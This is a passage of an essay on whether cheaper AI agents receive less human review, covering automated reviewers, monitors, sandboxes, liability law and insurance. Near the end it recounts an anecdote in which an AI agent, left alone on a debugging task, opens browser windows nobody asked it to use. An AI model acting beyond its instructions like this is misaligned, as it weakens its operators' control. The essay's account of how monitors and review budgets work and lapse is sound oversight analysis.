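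Lower prices also don't necessarily reduce total spending on agents. In mid-2025, Claude Code cost an average of $6 per developer per day, according to Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively*. That average has since roughly doubled, even though the company's newer Sonnet models cost less per token than Sonnet 4 did then, so developers appear to be using many more tokens.

Some managers may also cut review because it looks too expensive beside a run that costs cents, though the evidence for this is weak. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a user complained that the automated reviewer accounted for far more activity than the models the company had chosen, and asked whether anyone could turn it off. A budget can also reduce review without anyone deciding that a particular change is safe. When an organization reaches its monthly spending cap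 for Anthropic's code review, the service skips further reviews, regardless of what the changes might damage.

The incentive is worse if other people bear the loss. If the operator in the last row of the table would pay only 5% of the $200,000, a review that catches two thirds of failures would be worth $6.67 to the operator, less than the $8 it costs.

### Why they may not

Automated review is getting cheaper along with the agents. If a 2-cent check caught half of failures, it would be worthwhile whenever a failure cost the operator more than about $36. The five-minute human review is worthwhile only when a failure costs more than about $12,500, even if the reviewer catches two thirds of failures. Automated checks could therefore be worthwhile for many tasks that would never justify a person's time.

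It is less certain that such a check would catch half of an agent's failures. In tests on Claude Fable 5, Zhang and colleagues' technique flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. But those tests measured how well it detected misuse by users, not Claude's own mistakes. The same model also does the work and checks it, so if it misinterprets what the user wants, it may approve the resulting mistake.

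A different model can check the work. Anthropic's *A guide to cost visibility and control in Claude* recommends having a smaller model do most of a task and call a more capable one at important moments, such as before the work ships. If Fable read the 15,000 tokens that Haiku wrote in the one-hour session and replied with 500, the review would cost about 14 cents, which is more than the 9-cent run but still very little.

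Companies already pay for reviews that can cost more than the work they check. Anthropic runs its $15-to-$25 review on nearly every code change, and OpenAI has an automated reviewer check every change. Both companies sell coding agents and may be more enthusiastic than most, but their practice suggests that operators don't simply compare the price of a review with the price of a run.

This is only partly a reason to expect continued supervision, because automated review replaces people. OpenAI reports that sessions with its automated reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. People can therefore do much less reviewing even as the number of checks rises.

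Hard limits also don't get weaker when the agent gets cheaper. A database that blocks deletions will block them whether the agent runs on Haiku or Fable. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) argues that the damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach, which a warning in its instructions doesn't limit. Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, so that good results in one class don't give it authority in another.

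The 1,000-agent proof relied on such limits. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access, a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and another monitor reviewed the team's actions afterwards. The proof language also let a computer check every step, so nobody had to read the code to verify the proof. These conditions explain the lack of human steering better than price does, since the agents ran on an early version of Fable 5.2, which costs far more per token than Haiku. Most office tasks lack an equally reliable test of success.

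*Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes scoring agents in banking by their potential harm, autonomy and access to tools. Before use, agents in the top tier would have to pass tests against malicious instructions and supply at least 500 samples of their reasoning, while agents in the lowest tier would need only checks of their output. An agent's price doesn't affect its score. The only evidence for the proposal is a simulation of 17 agents, but it shows how a bank could keep close control of a dangerous agent that costs almost nothing.

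As agents get cheaper, people will probably spend less time reviewing each run, mostly because there will be more runs. Whether dangerous runs also lose protection depends on how well automated reviewers work, whether operators limit what agents can access, and who pays for the damage.

### What courts and insurers have done

Several legal decisions and laws make it harder to blame the AI. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misled about bereavement discounts. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The airline couldn't escape responsibility by leaving a cheap system unsupervised, though the damages were only about 650 Canadian dollars and the decision doesn't bind other courts.

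California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026. Anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still use other defenses, such as arguing that they didn't cause the harm, so the law doesn't make operators liable for everything their agents do.

Some of the responsibility falls on the companies that make AI systems. In 2024, a US federal judge let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which sells applicant-screening software, on the theory that the company acted as an agent of the employers using the software. From December 9, 2026, new EU rules treat software, including AI, as a product, so manufacturers can owe compensation for defects even if they weren't careless. The rules let individuals claim for injuries and for damage to personal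 property or data. If an AI agent deleted a business's customer database, the business would have to rely on its contract or other law.

Insurers have both withdrawn cover for AI and created new kinds. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude harm arising from generative AI. The Financial Times had reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley were seeking regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions. Armilla began selling cover through Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup founded to insure agents, combines cover with a safety standard and audits.

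An insurance exclusion gives a wealthy company more reason to supervise its agents, but gives much less reason to a company with too few assets to pay for an accident. Insurance that depends on an audit could work better for such companies, if the audit shows how closely they supervise their riskiest agents. An insurer might decide that sandboxes and spending caps are easier to inspect than human attention, and give discounts for those instead.

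### When a run is no longer disposable

An agent run becomes expensive to lose if it has accumulated work or knowledge that exists nowhere else. The original 11-day proof used about 6 billion output tokens. At Fable 5.1's list price of $50 per million, those tokens would have cost about $300,000, so losing all the work on the last day would have been very costly.

Good design can keep each agent disposable even when the project is valuable. In the 1,000-agent experiment, agents stored finished proofs in a shared code repository and their notes and tasks in a database, so the team could lose an agent without losing what it had already shared. Similarly, if an assistant has spent a year learning a client's preferences, its owner has good reason to back up its memory, but backups are much cheaper than having someone watch it.

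Broad credentials increase the harm an agent could do to others without making the agent more expensive. If an agent on a nine-cent run has a permanent key to a customer database, stopping the run doesn't cancel the key, and the agent may already have copied it elsewhere. An operator can reduce this risk by issuing keys that expire when the run ends and open only what the task requires.

### Expensive models, unwatched runs

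Developers take extra precautions with some expensive models, but mainly because those models are more capable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, automatic safeguards send many questions about cybersecurity and biology to less capable models. The company also requires 30 days of data retention by default to monitor Fable models for safety. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* reports extensive safety testing for the cheap model too. Training-compute thresholds similarly place duties on a model's developer, not on the person who runs an agent on it.

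Testing before release can justify supervising each run less if it makes failures rarer. It also costs little per run, because the developer pays for it once. If $10 million of testing covered a billion runs, it would add one cent to each. But a developer can't test every computer, password and business process that customers will connect to the model.

People also leave expensive agents unattended. *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive* (Willison, 2026) describes asking Claude Fable 5 to find the cause of an unwanted scrollbar, then leaving to do a household task. Willison returned a few minutes later to find the agent opening browser windows, although nobody had told it to use browser automation. The incident was harmless. A run that costs a dollar an hour hardly feels expensive, even if the model cost a great deal to train.

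### What to measure

The average supervision per run would be misleading, because it can fall even when dangerous runs get as much attention as before. Suppose a firm has 1,000 runs a month, of which 100 can change live customer data. Reviewers spend five minutes on each of those and ignore the rest, which averages 30 seconds per run. Agents then become cheaper, and the firm has 10,000 runs a month, of which 150 can change live data. If reviewers still spend five minutes on each of those 150, the average falls to 4.5 seconds.

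A better measure would be how many minutes people spend supervising runs with the same access and the same possible damage. If those minutes fall as the number of runs grows, and neither failure rates nor hard limits have improved, cheap agents are getting too little supervision. If the minutes stay the same, or operators replace them with limits that prevent as much damage, the fall in the average is mostly harmless.

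Spending caps offer another way to test whether companies base review on the damage a mistake could do. When the review budget runs out, a company that does so will stop reviewing drafts but keep reviewing changes to live data. If it stops all review until the next month, cost is overriding risk. Insurance records could show whether companies that lose their AI cover add reviewers or limits, and whether insurers charge companies less for adding them.

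An agent's developer could also test the effect of price directly by showing users the cost of the current run beside each approval request. Half the users would see 2 cents and the other half $2, with the same model, task and permissions. A few requests would contain a dangerous but simulated command. If about 14% of users normally refuse such a command, the test would need about 1,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 19%. Varying the possible damage as well would show whether people who see a low price review requests less carefully even when the agent can delete a customer's data.
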